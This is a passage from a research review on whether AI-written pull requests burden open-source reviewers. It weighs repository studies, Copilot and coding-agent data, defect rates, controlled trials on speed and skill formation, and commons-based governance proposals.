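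A maintainer who leaves may not be able to say why, since volunteers also quit because they change jobs, have children or lose interest. To tell whether AI-assisted contributions were a cause, a researcher would have to follow the same maintainers for several years and compare those who received a flood of them with those who didn't. Stenberg's account comes closest to following one team over time. In May he expected curl to survive the pressure without outside help, and in October his team was still reading every report.

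## What repository data show

GitHub's records cover every public project on the site, including those whose maintainers never answer surveys. For each pull request, the records show who opened it, how many lines it changed, and when somebody merged or closed it. They don't show how long anyone spent reading it, and they seldom show whether the author used AI. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a maintainer's label or an agent's name on the request.

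### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Some maintainers mark slop when they reject it, by adding a label or rewriting the title. Vanderose and University of Namur colleagues Hugo Raskin and Xavier Devroey searched for these marks in 10,000 popular and mature repositories, from each project's first pull request to the end of July 2026. They looked for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and for labels with similar wording. They checked the 1,959 matches by hand and removed 173 false ones, including some where "slop" meant something unrelated, which left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories.

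The earliest flagged pull request dates from July 2024. Maintainers flagged at most a handful of each month's pull requests until September 2025, when the count reached 13. The count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then leveled off at 327 in June and 335 in July. Nearly all of the flagged pull requests are more recent than the posts in the forum study.

Most of the pull requests were small. The median request changed 37 lines in two files. The median was also two files for ordinary pull requests in a 2014 study, long before AI coding tools. A few enormous requests pull the average up to almost 1,800 lines. The 500-line limit that some posters in the forum study used would have let most of the requests through.

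Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, compared with about 85% in the 2014 study. Most of this gap comes from how the researchers found the requests, since a maintainer who renames a pull request "slop" has usually decided to reject it. Half of the rejected requests closed within about six and a half hours, but this doesn't show how long maintainers worked on them. A maintainer may reject a request in ten seconds or spend an hour on it first. The median request received one comment.

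The researchers also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed the requests, sometimes finding several reasons for one request. The most common stated reason was a breach of the project's AI policy (141 requests). In 122 cases the changes made no sense to the maintainer, and in 92 the maintainer saw no value in them. Another 76 duplicated a request that was already open, and 64 didn't fix the intended problem. In 117 cases the maintainer's only explanation was that the request looked AI-generated. The paper's table lists 439 cases with no reason given, about a quarter of the total, although Vanderose and colleagues write that most requests were closed or flagged without one. Two projects account for 339 of the 439 cases.

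About 4% of the authors objected to the label. This mildly reassures the researchers about the maintainers' judgment, but a person who sends one request and never comes back wouldn't object even if the label were mistaken.

### How much the labels miss

Vanderose and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. Their search misses slop that maintainers close without comment or label "invalid". People also delete pull requests, and seven of the flagged ones disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could read them closely. The 76 repositories where the search terms appeared are under 1% of the sample, but many others may have received slop.

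The growth in the count is harder to interpret than its size. "Slop" became a popular insult during the same period, so some maintainers may have started to label requests they would previously have closed without comment. Human beginners may also have written a few of the flagged requests. The count is therefore a minimum for what maintainers regarded as slop, which may differ from what AI produced.

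Two projects supply about 42% of the dataset. Transformers, a library for running AI models, has 454 flagged requests, and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs in Python, has 291. The median for the 76 projects is between four and five requests over two years. The monthly totals therefore depend heavily on when two groups of maintainers began labeling and how consistently they did it, as well as on the amount of slop. These two projects can't explain the whole rise, though, because 14 projects received their first flagged request in May 2026, more than in any other month.

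The flagged requests came from 1,074 people. At Click, 256 people sent 291 requests, so banning each person after a first offense would have prevented at most 35. This looks more like Hardin's pasture than an attack by a few people, but it doesn't rule out spam, because someone who sends similar changes to fifty projects appears in the dataset only once if only one of those projects uses the label.

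### A forecast for 2025

Another approach is to count all pull requests, whoever wrote them, and check whether the total is higher than expected. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) does this for 294 widely used repositories, alongside interviews and a survey about remedies. The data cover 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding accounts whose names mark them as bots.

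The study compared these projects' weekly numbers in 2025 with a forecast, because there were no similar projects that AI hadn't reached. The forecast came from a statistical model fitted to the usual weekly numbers in 2023 and 2024 and how much they varied. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and the actual numbers.

Suppose a shop has sold about 100 umbrellas a week for two years, sometimes 90 and sometimes 110. If it averages 107 a week in the third year, the model can show whether luck is a likely explanation, but not whether rain or a new advertisement caused the increase.

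| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week, all projects | Pull requests compared with forecast | Merge rate compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 520 | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| People who contributed more than once | 497 | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time contributors | 25 | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The average increase is modest for what Afroz and colleagues describe as an ecosystem-wide crisis. The 294 repositories together received 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, or about 1.8 each on top of an expected 26. If each extra pull request takes half an hour to review, the average project needs just under one extra hour of reviewing a week. That is far from a denial of service, though it would matter to a volunteer who has two hours to spare.

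Some projects had a much larger increase. Kibana, a data-visualization program made by Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 is about a third of the estimated excess for all 294 projects, so the typical project probably gained fewer than 1.8 a week. A company whose own programmers send more pull requests can also assign more programmers to review them.

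Most of the extra requests came from repeat contributors. One-time contributors added only 25 requests a week across all the projects, or about one per project every 12 weeks. This is consistent with regular contributors using AI to work faster, and it doesn't fit the idea of strangers who submit slop once and vanish.

The merge rate for one-time contributors changed much more, falling from an estimated 50% to about 40%. Combined with the small rise in volume, this left roughly 53 more unmerged requests a week across the 294 projects, or one more per project every five or six weeks. Reviewers would hardly notice the increase, but a newcomer's chance of getting a request merged fell by almost a fifth. The data don't show whether this happened because newcomers sent worse changes or because maintainers became more suspicious of strangers now that polished code no longer suggests effort.

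### Problems with the forecast

The merge rates in the table are inconsistent. Every contributor is either one-time or repeat, yet the overall rate fell by less than the rate in either group. Repeat contributors made about 95% of the requests, so the two group figures imply an overall decline of about 4%. Afroz and colleagues forecast each row separately, so the rows needn't agree exactly, but a discrepancy of three percentage points is large compared with an estimated overall decline of 1%.

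Recent pull requests also had less time to be merged. One opened in January 2023 had about three years before the study period ended, while one opened in late December 2025 had only days, plus any time before the researchers collected its status. The researchers describe no correction for this. The distortion may be small for pull requests, since most projects decide on them quickly, but issues can stay open for years. The share of issues completed fell most steeply at the end of 2025, as would happen if many of them hadn't been dealt with yet.

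The study doesn't detect AI use in any individual contribution. It treats the whole of 2025 as the period of AI adoption because that is when complaints became common. Programmers had been able to buy Copilot since 2022, and coding agents spread during 2025, so January 1 isn't a natural dividing line. The study would also count anything else that changed in 2025, including ordinary growth, as an effect of AI.

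Afroz and colleagues checked for this problem with a placebo test. They reran the analysis as if the change had happened in January 2024, expecting to find no effect. For pull requests they found no significant effect, which makes it less likely that they mistook an older trend for a new one. For issues they did find one, so issue activity had evidently begun to change before the supposed arrival of AI. The number of issues in 2025 was 8.1% below the forecast, but this drop is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

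These figures also end before the busiest period. Flagged slop rose sharply only in 2026, and GitHub's total of merged pull requests appears to have more than doubled since 2025. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) found that 77.8% of 239 reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Most reviewers can notice an increase even if it is small, and these reviewers had also seen most of another year of pull requests after the figures end.

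The 294 projects received roughly 35,000 pull requests a month in 2025. Even if the 10,000 repositories that Vanderose and colleagues searched received no more than that in total, the 335 pull requests labelled as slop in July 2026 would be only about 1% of them. Maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey estimated the share of slop at about a quarter. Either only a small fraction of what maintainers consider slop gets labelled, or their estimates are far too high, and both are probably true to some extent.

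### Two studies of Copilot that seem to disagree

Researchers have better methods for isolating the effect of a particular tool. Two groups studied GitHub Copilot when it was still a code-completion tool, which suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. One group found that experienced developers reviewed more code and wrote less. The other found that maintainers with free access shifted toward coding.

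*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined activity in Microsoft-owned open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. The researchers compared how activity changed in the supported and unsupported languages. If reviews rose by 10% among Python programmers and by 4% among Java programmers, for example, they would attribute the difference to Copilot.

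The researchers sorted 1,699 contributors by how many commits they had made before the preview. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits afterward and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom the researchers call core contributors, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. This looks like the burden shift in the commons argument.

The increase in reviewing is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% decrease to a 14% increase, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve. The estimated increase is also small, at about ten extra reviews a year for each core contributor. The evidence is firmer that these contributors spread their reviewing over about 5% more projects.

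The drop in commits has other possible explanations. Core contributors opened about as many pull requests as before, so they may have saved their work in fewer, larger commits. People who are unusually active one year also tend to be less active the next, while the least active tend to become more active. The results follow this pattern closely, with the largest gain in the least active quarter of programmers and the largest loss in the most active quarter. Comparing each group with equally active programmers in the other languages would remove the problem, but the paper's equations leave it unclear whether Xu and colleagues did so. Still, this tendency wouldn't explain why core contributors reviewed more.

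*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) covered the next two years, from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub used a secret ranking to give maintainers of its most important open-source projects free access to Copilot. The researchers compared maintainers just inside the cutoff with those just outside it, since the two groups should be similar apart from the free access. Among those with free access, coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher and project management's share was 10 points lower. GitHub helped fund the research, and two of the five authors worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

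The effect is surprisingly large given how few people used the tool. The paper's figures imply that about 10% of the developers just outside the cutoff ever used Copilot, compared with 16% just inside it. Project management made up about 40% of a typical developer's activity, so even if every Copilot user had started at that level and stopped completely, the average share would have fallen by only about six and a half points. The rest of the effect could come from changes among colleagues who didn't use Copilot, or from another difference between projects on the two sides of the cutoff.

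The results seem to conflict because Hoffmann and colleagues count reviewing pull requests as "project management". The conflict may partly arise because they mainly report shares of activity, while Xu and colleagues count reviews. A maintainer who goes from 10 commits and 10 reviews a month to 20 commits and 12 reviews does more reviewing, although its share falls from 50% to 38%. This can't fully explain the conflict, because Hoffmann and colleagues report similar results for absolute amounts, and the core contributors in Xu and colleagues' study made fewer commits, not more.

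A better explanation is that one study measures the effect of having Copilot and the other includes the effect of other people having it. Suppose two maintainers each receive ten extra pull requests from outsiders with AI tools, but only one maintainer has free Copilot. Comparing them shows how the tool helps its user. It can't show the burden of the extra requests, because both maintainers received them. The comparison of programming languages can capture that burden, since the preview could affect both a project's contributors and its reviewers.

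On this reading, both results could be right, and together they would fit the commons argument. Differences between Microsoft's projects and other popular projects may also explain some of the difference in results. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) found that reviews took longer after Copilot's arrival for changes from both core and peripheral developers, which supports the idea of a shared burden. All three studies describe a tool that completed lines of code, whereas agents can now write the whole pull request.

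### Pull requests written by agents

Many coding agents leave their name on the pull requests they open, so researchers can count those pull requests. Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the subset from popular repositories contains 33,596 pull requests, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two-thirds of them, and Claude Code wrote only 459. Results from AIDev are therefore mostly about Codex as it worked in mid-2025.

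An agent's pull request isn't necessarily slop. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from agents in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Maintainers had merged 61% of them. Many people who use agents are presumably regular project members, who can test an agent's work before anyone else sees it.

Maintainers still accept agents' work less often than people's, according to research summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). One study compared pull requests that developers created with Claude Code to those they had written without it for the same projects. The Claude Code requests had a lower merge rate, even though the developers' reputations were the same. However, people may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate code quality.

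Reputation seems to matter a great deal. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to the outcome, whether an agent or a human wrote the request. A stranger's request may therefore fail for reasons largely unrelated to whether an agent wrote it.

Many rejections also have nothing to do with bad code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research that found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected agent requests. In others, somebody else had already solved the problem, or the reviewers had stopped responding. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 closed agent requests that found no visible reason for a third of the rejections. Counting every rejected request as slop would badly overstate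 the amount of slop.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written requests. The added review is good for quality but means more work for reviewers. People reviewed fewer than 50 of every 100 merged agent requests in mid-2025 and about 86 in early 2026, so their work would have increased by more than 70% even if agents had sent no more requests than before.

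How independent those reviews were depends on how one classifies the developer who started the agent. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests in the same data, that developer was the only person to examine the request, compared with 21.5% for human-written requests. Agents' requests get more independent review than people's if the developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues stress that other reasonable choices can also reverse a result. For the commons argument, the developer is better treated as the author, because reading the output of one's own agent takes nobody else's time.

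*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines projects that adopted Copilot's automated reviewer after its release in 2025. Review of human-written pull requests became more efficient, but those from bots took longer to review and merge. Maintainers also received many more pull requests at first and had more reviewing to do. Human contributions later declined, while the increase from bots persisted. Faster reviewing seems to have attracted more pull requests.

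### Defects after merging

If tired reviewers let bad code through, projects should later have to repair it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests by AI agents from the AIDev dataset for 30 days to find later pull requests that corrected them. Two people labeled a sample of possible fixes, and an AI model judged the rest. In a later check, 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

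Over the same months of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's, a difference of about 13 per 1,000. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These figures exclude problems that took longer than a month to surface.

The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%. This weakens the idea that people must fix agents' mistakes, though someone may still have to notice the fault and review the fix. Agents also make fixes easier to produce, so their users may correct small faults that other programmers would have left alone.

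*Not All Agents Are Equal* (September 2026) compared five agents and found that their code needed no more follow-up work per line than human-written code. The two results are compatible because the earlier one is measured per pull request and this one per line. A 400-line change that needs two repairs has fewer repairs per line than a 50-line change that needs one.

The same comparison found large differences between agents, which an average would hide. The odds that maintainers later reverted a merged change, removing it from the program, ranged from half those for human-written code with the best agent to 1.31 times as high with the worst. Neither study supports some 2025 posters' fear of a severe decline in quality across all software, but both cover only code that maintainers had chosen to merge.

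### Review time inside companies

Companies have more data on code review than outsiders do, but they publish less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined one company before and after a "2x mandate" that came with wide adoption of AI tools. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

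This doesn't mean people did less reviewing. If the number of pull requests had doubled, for example, the number with a human review would still have risen by about half. AI-written requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge. The company's queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed. Both measures track elapsed time, which includes waiting for a busy colleague as well as reading.

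The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than to open a new feature. The AI reviews may have caught what people missed, or many of the human reviews that disappeared may have added little. The faults may also have taken more than two weeks to appear.

A much higher, widely quoted figure comes from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's 2025 data, in which review time was up 91% in teams with high AI adoption, and those teams merged 98% more pull requests. The pull requests were also much larger on average, which would lengthen reviews whoever wrote the code. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from other teams in other ways, so the full 91% can't be attributed to AI. The comparison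 of AI-written and other pull requests within one company avoids some of this problem, but it describes only that company.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) reports on another large multinational, where developers had wide access to AI coding tools. AI handled low-level problems in the code, but the review burden grew and reviews became shallower. Developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try AI tools, so the tools may have helped people who would otherwise have been further behind.

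## What controlled experiments show about speed, quality and learning

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who uses AI, which they can't do when they study company records. With enough people in each group, the groups will be similar in skill, workload and enthusiasm, so AI is the most likely explanation for any difference in their results.

The commons argument holds only if AI use benefits the person using it and harms someone else. The forum posts of 2025 can't establish the benefit or the harm, because the posters couldn't know how long the same work would have taken without AI.

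### How much time authors save

Developers can be badly wrong about their own speed. From February to June 2025, the research organization METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, typically the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers thought AI was saving them time, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

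That result no longer describes current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. More developers were now using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4% for the 47 newcomers. A task that takes an hour without AI would have taken 71 minutes with it in the first trial. In the second, it would have taken 49 minutes for the returning developers and 58 for the newcomers. Both estimates are still consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%.

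METR considers these estimates of time saved unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would require them to do half their tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

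Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each but doesn't help with the rest, so it saves 40 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with to a trial, the trial would show no saving.

Agents also made hours harder to count, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is therefore changing the design. Its options include shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. A reanalysis from March 2026, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the speedup at 5% to 25%, depending on the developers and tasks considered. It deliberately favored high estimates to see how much the missing tasks might have lowered the measured speedup.

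Larger trials of older tools found clearer gains. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, and junior developers gained most. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that research by Cui's group found Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by 8% to 9% at Accenture. This left colleagues with more pull requests to review.

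The size of the gain depends heavily on the task and on what researchers measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the field in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a typical study used only five. They concluded that AI assistants can help but that no simple figure holds across settings.

Most of these trials also measure careful work. METR's developers were improving projects they would have to keep working with, whereas a stranger who wants a merged change for a CV can skip the checking and save much more time. Students with no stake in the code come closer to that stranger. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two randomly assigned tools, both running GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited their code. The other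 was a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. In 79% of their prompts, they copied requirements from the task description. Stronger students did better than weaker ones with the chatbot, but nearly everyone scored well with the agent. This supports the idea that readers can no longer judge from finished code how much its author knows. Today's agents are more capable than GPT-4.1, so they probably hide differences in skill on harder tasks too.

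### Working on code that someone else wrote with AI

Borg and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment in late 2024 to test whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to change. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a recipe website written in Java. About half used AI, most often Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. In the second stage, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals.

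The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. Chance could easily explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished programs scored almost the same on an automated measure of code quality (8.49 and 8.44 out of 10), and the tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups. The researchers didn't count defects, but they accepted only solutions that passed a set of tests.

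This is mildly reassuring about AI-assisted code in general, but it is weaker evidence about slop. First-stage solutions also had to pass the tests, so nobody in the second stage had to work with a broken one. Only a third of the people assigned to the second stage finished, and the results would leave out anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too hard to understand. The trial also had only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. About half the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

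Extending a program is also different from reviewing a change to it. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, while the largest solution written without AI added 660. A developer extending the program can ignore most of those lines, but a reviewer has to decide whether they belong. Such cases were rare, and the median AI-assisted solution was shorter than the median solution written without AI (123 lines versus 166).

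The participants mostly used AI that suggested or discussed code, and they worked on a small program for a few hours. The results may not hold for an agent that makes hundreds of changes to a ten-year-old project.

Two newer studies test agents, but they also use agents in place of the developers who later work on the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote working functions that the researchers had removed from real projects. An agent then tried to complete a follow-up task twice, once starting from the agents' version and once from the original human code. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

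Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set. In the worst case, GLM 4.7's success rate fell from 45% to 32%. When only one of the two attempts at a task succeeded, the successful attempt was built on human code 64% of the time. Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. The clearest predictors were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors. For example, an agent might write a function that rejects an empty date when the original accepted it.

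The tests for the follow-up task came from the original projects, so they may have given human code an advantage by favoring code that handles unusual input as the original did. Patel and colleagues left human developers out of the follow-up because they would have had to recruit a great many, so their result doesn't show how much longer a person would take.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through 100 sequences of three tasks in 50 Python projects. Agents did worse when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the human developers' versions. The extra difficulty came from tests that the agents had broken earlier and never repaired, and the code itself was no harder to change. Rejecting any change that breaks a test should therefore prevent much of this difficulty. It may not prevent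 all of it, because Patel and colleagues found a gap even though they used only code that still passed its original tests. Three tasks is also a very short history for a project that people maintain for years.

### Measuring the reviewer's time

The commons argument depends most on the time that reviewers lose. Few trials have measured this, and two of those did so indirectly.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

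The participants looked longer at the same code when they thought AI had written it. The AI label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a complicated 25-line passage, and made almost no difference on very short ones. Many said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length, which suggests they read it no more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

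The code was identical, so its quality can't explain the extra time. The labeled passages were also highlighted, which may explain some of it, since highlighting attracts attention whatever the label says. But the interviews suggest that suspicion contributed too. One game developer would assume that a person who wrote strangely complex code had a reason for going to the trouble, but didn't assume the same of AI. Because the tool was fictional, better models don't make the result obsolete, though reviewers might stop spending the extra time if they come to trust AI more.

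*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and drafts a fix for the author of the change. Meta tested it with GPT-4o on real work in October and November 2024, in a trial that randomly showed or withheld the drafts. Reviewers could see the drafts too and began checking them. When the drafts were shown, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 5.5% or 6.7% longer looking at the changes (the paper gives both figures). For someone who reviews five hours a week, that adds less than 25 minutes a week.

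Meta then hid the drafts from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and a second trial found no significant slowdown. This is a small, clear example of AI output taking up the time of people who hadn't asked for it. The remedy was easy, and it worked because one company controlled what every reviewer saw. The drafts were short fixes to changes already under review, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much work it takes to review an agent's entire pull request.

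Neither trial compares reviewing AI-written changes with reviewing human-written ones, and surveys can't fill that gap. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked the activities that took most of their time, and running the code themselves ranked about one place higher, out of eight, when AI had written the change. These rankings show how reviewers divide their time, but not whether they spend more time on AI-written changes.

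A direct test would give reviewers a random mix of pull requests written with and without AI, then record how many minutes they spent and which faults they missed. It would have to include pull requests that deserve rejection, since those are what maintainers call slop. Ideally it would also last long enough to show whether tired reviewers become careless or quit.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

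Experiments have tested the fear about future reviewers more directly. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without one. Anthropic's summary of the experiment doesn't name the model, but describes a chat assistant that could see the participant's code and produce the correct answer on request.

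The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the people who coded by hand would have beaten the average AI user. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

People used the assistant in very different ways, which the average does not show. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

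| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
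| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. Participants chose their own approach, so the difference doesn't establish that asking questions protects learning. People who already understood more may have asked better questions, and the groups are also tiny.

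The people who handed everything over to AI finished about five minutes sooner than the average person coding by hand. That is a real private gain on a 25-minute task, but they learned less.

The AI group fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill of spotting that code is wrong and working out why, which gives reviewers particular reason to worry. The participants without AI had made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. This fits the Catch-22 about gaining experience that one developer described in 2025.

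The students who built the web game showed a similar gap when Balepur and colleagues asked them about the code they had just submitted. The agent's users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot's users. Agent users who approved edits file by file understood more than those who accepted everything automatically, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. All the students then had to extend their programs without the agent. Its former users did only slightly better than the chatbot group, although they had started with better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage.

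These results help explain why some contributors submit a polished pull request and then can't answer a maintainer's questions. Ordinary students who wanted to finish an assignment ended up in the same position within an hour, so these contributors aren't necessarily lazy or dishonest.

Better agents could make the problem worse by giving people less reason to write anything themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the researchers took it away. But better agents may also reduce the need for the skills people fail to learn. One student asked what the point of learning was if AI could build the program anyway. The answer depends on whether projects will still need people to review code in ten years, which a quiz can't show.

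The quiz scores are also weak evidence of a shortage of reviewers. Shen and Tamkin tested people minutes after they first used a new library, and acknowledge that the scores may not predict their later skill. They did not test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, another fear in the forum posts.

Longer-term evidence is weaker because it doesn't come from experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly. The pattern didn't appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite student competitions that ban AI. Those competitors may use AI to practice more effectively, or the competitions may select people who learn well under any conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's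 Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments are too small to show it and data on everyday AI use don't record what people learn.

Unlike lost reviewing time, lost learning also harms the programmer responsible for it, since someone who never learns to debug may fail an interview or a contest that bans AI. Programmers therefore have a selfish reason to keep learning, at least while employers test for the skill. Projects also lose potential future reviewers, but have no say in how programmers learn.

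## Rules and tools meant to protect reviewers

Ostrom studied communities that had shared a pasture, forest or irrigation system for generations and identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to follow. In the commons article, Baltes and colleagues turn each principle into a proposal for software projects, using an AI-assisted bug fix as their example.

### One bug fix under eight principles

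Suppose a project has adopted all eight proposals. Its program crashes when a user leaves a date field empty, and a contributor has used an AI agent to write a fix.

Ostrom's first principle is that a shared resource needs clear boundaries, so that everyone knows who may use it. Baltes and colleagues draw the boundary around contributions instead of people. Before anyone reviews the date fix, the contributor fills in a form stating which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the result. The requirements are the same whether or not the contributor reports using AI, because nobody can verify that they have disclosed all of it. Some agents keep session logs that the reviewer could consult, but these miss code pasted from a chatbot.

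This is very different from Ostrom's commons, where a village can keep strangers' cattle off its pasture. A form admits any stranger who completes it, so it only helps if completing it takes effort. In the earlier example, a merged change was worth ten hours of work to its author, so a three-minute draft was worthwhile if the project accepted more than 0.5% of such changes. A form that takes another 27 minutes raises that threshold to 5%, but if an agent fills it in within a minute, the threshold stays below 0.7%.

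The second principle is that rules should fit local conditions. A spelling correction might need one sentence of explanation, while a change to the login system needs tests and a detailed account. The date fix falls in between, but when reviewers are short of time, the project would require full evidence for every code change. Team leads would also track review time, rework and later defects for the project as a whole. Baltes and colleagues warn against using these figures to judge individuals, because people would then work to improve their figures.

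Under the third principle, people affected by a rule have a say in it. If the form discourages people with good small fixes, a contributor can open an issue and propose a shorter one, though only regular contributors are likely to do so.

Monitoring comes fourth, and software can do much of it. The project's tools run the contributor's new test on the old code, where the empty date should make it fail, and then on the repaired code, where it should pass. A test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug. The tools can also introduce small faults, such as a missing check for an empty date, to check whether the tests fail. This technique, called mutation testing, would expose many of the worthless tests that developers complained about in 2025.

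The fifth principle is that penalties should start small. If the contributor leaves out the explanation, a maintainer returns the fix and asks for one. Someone who repeatedly lies about using AI might face a limit on open pull requests or lose the right to merge. The sixth is that disputes should be easy to settle. A reviewer who doesn't understand the fix can ask the contributor to explain it, and a contributor who finds the request or a rejection unfair can appeal to a designated maintainer. In a project with only one maintainer, the appeal goes to the person who made the decision.

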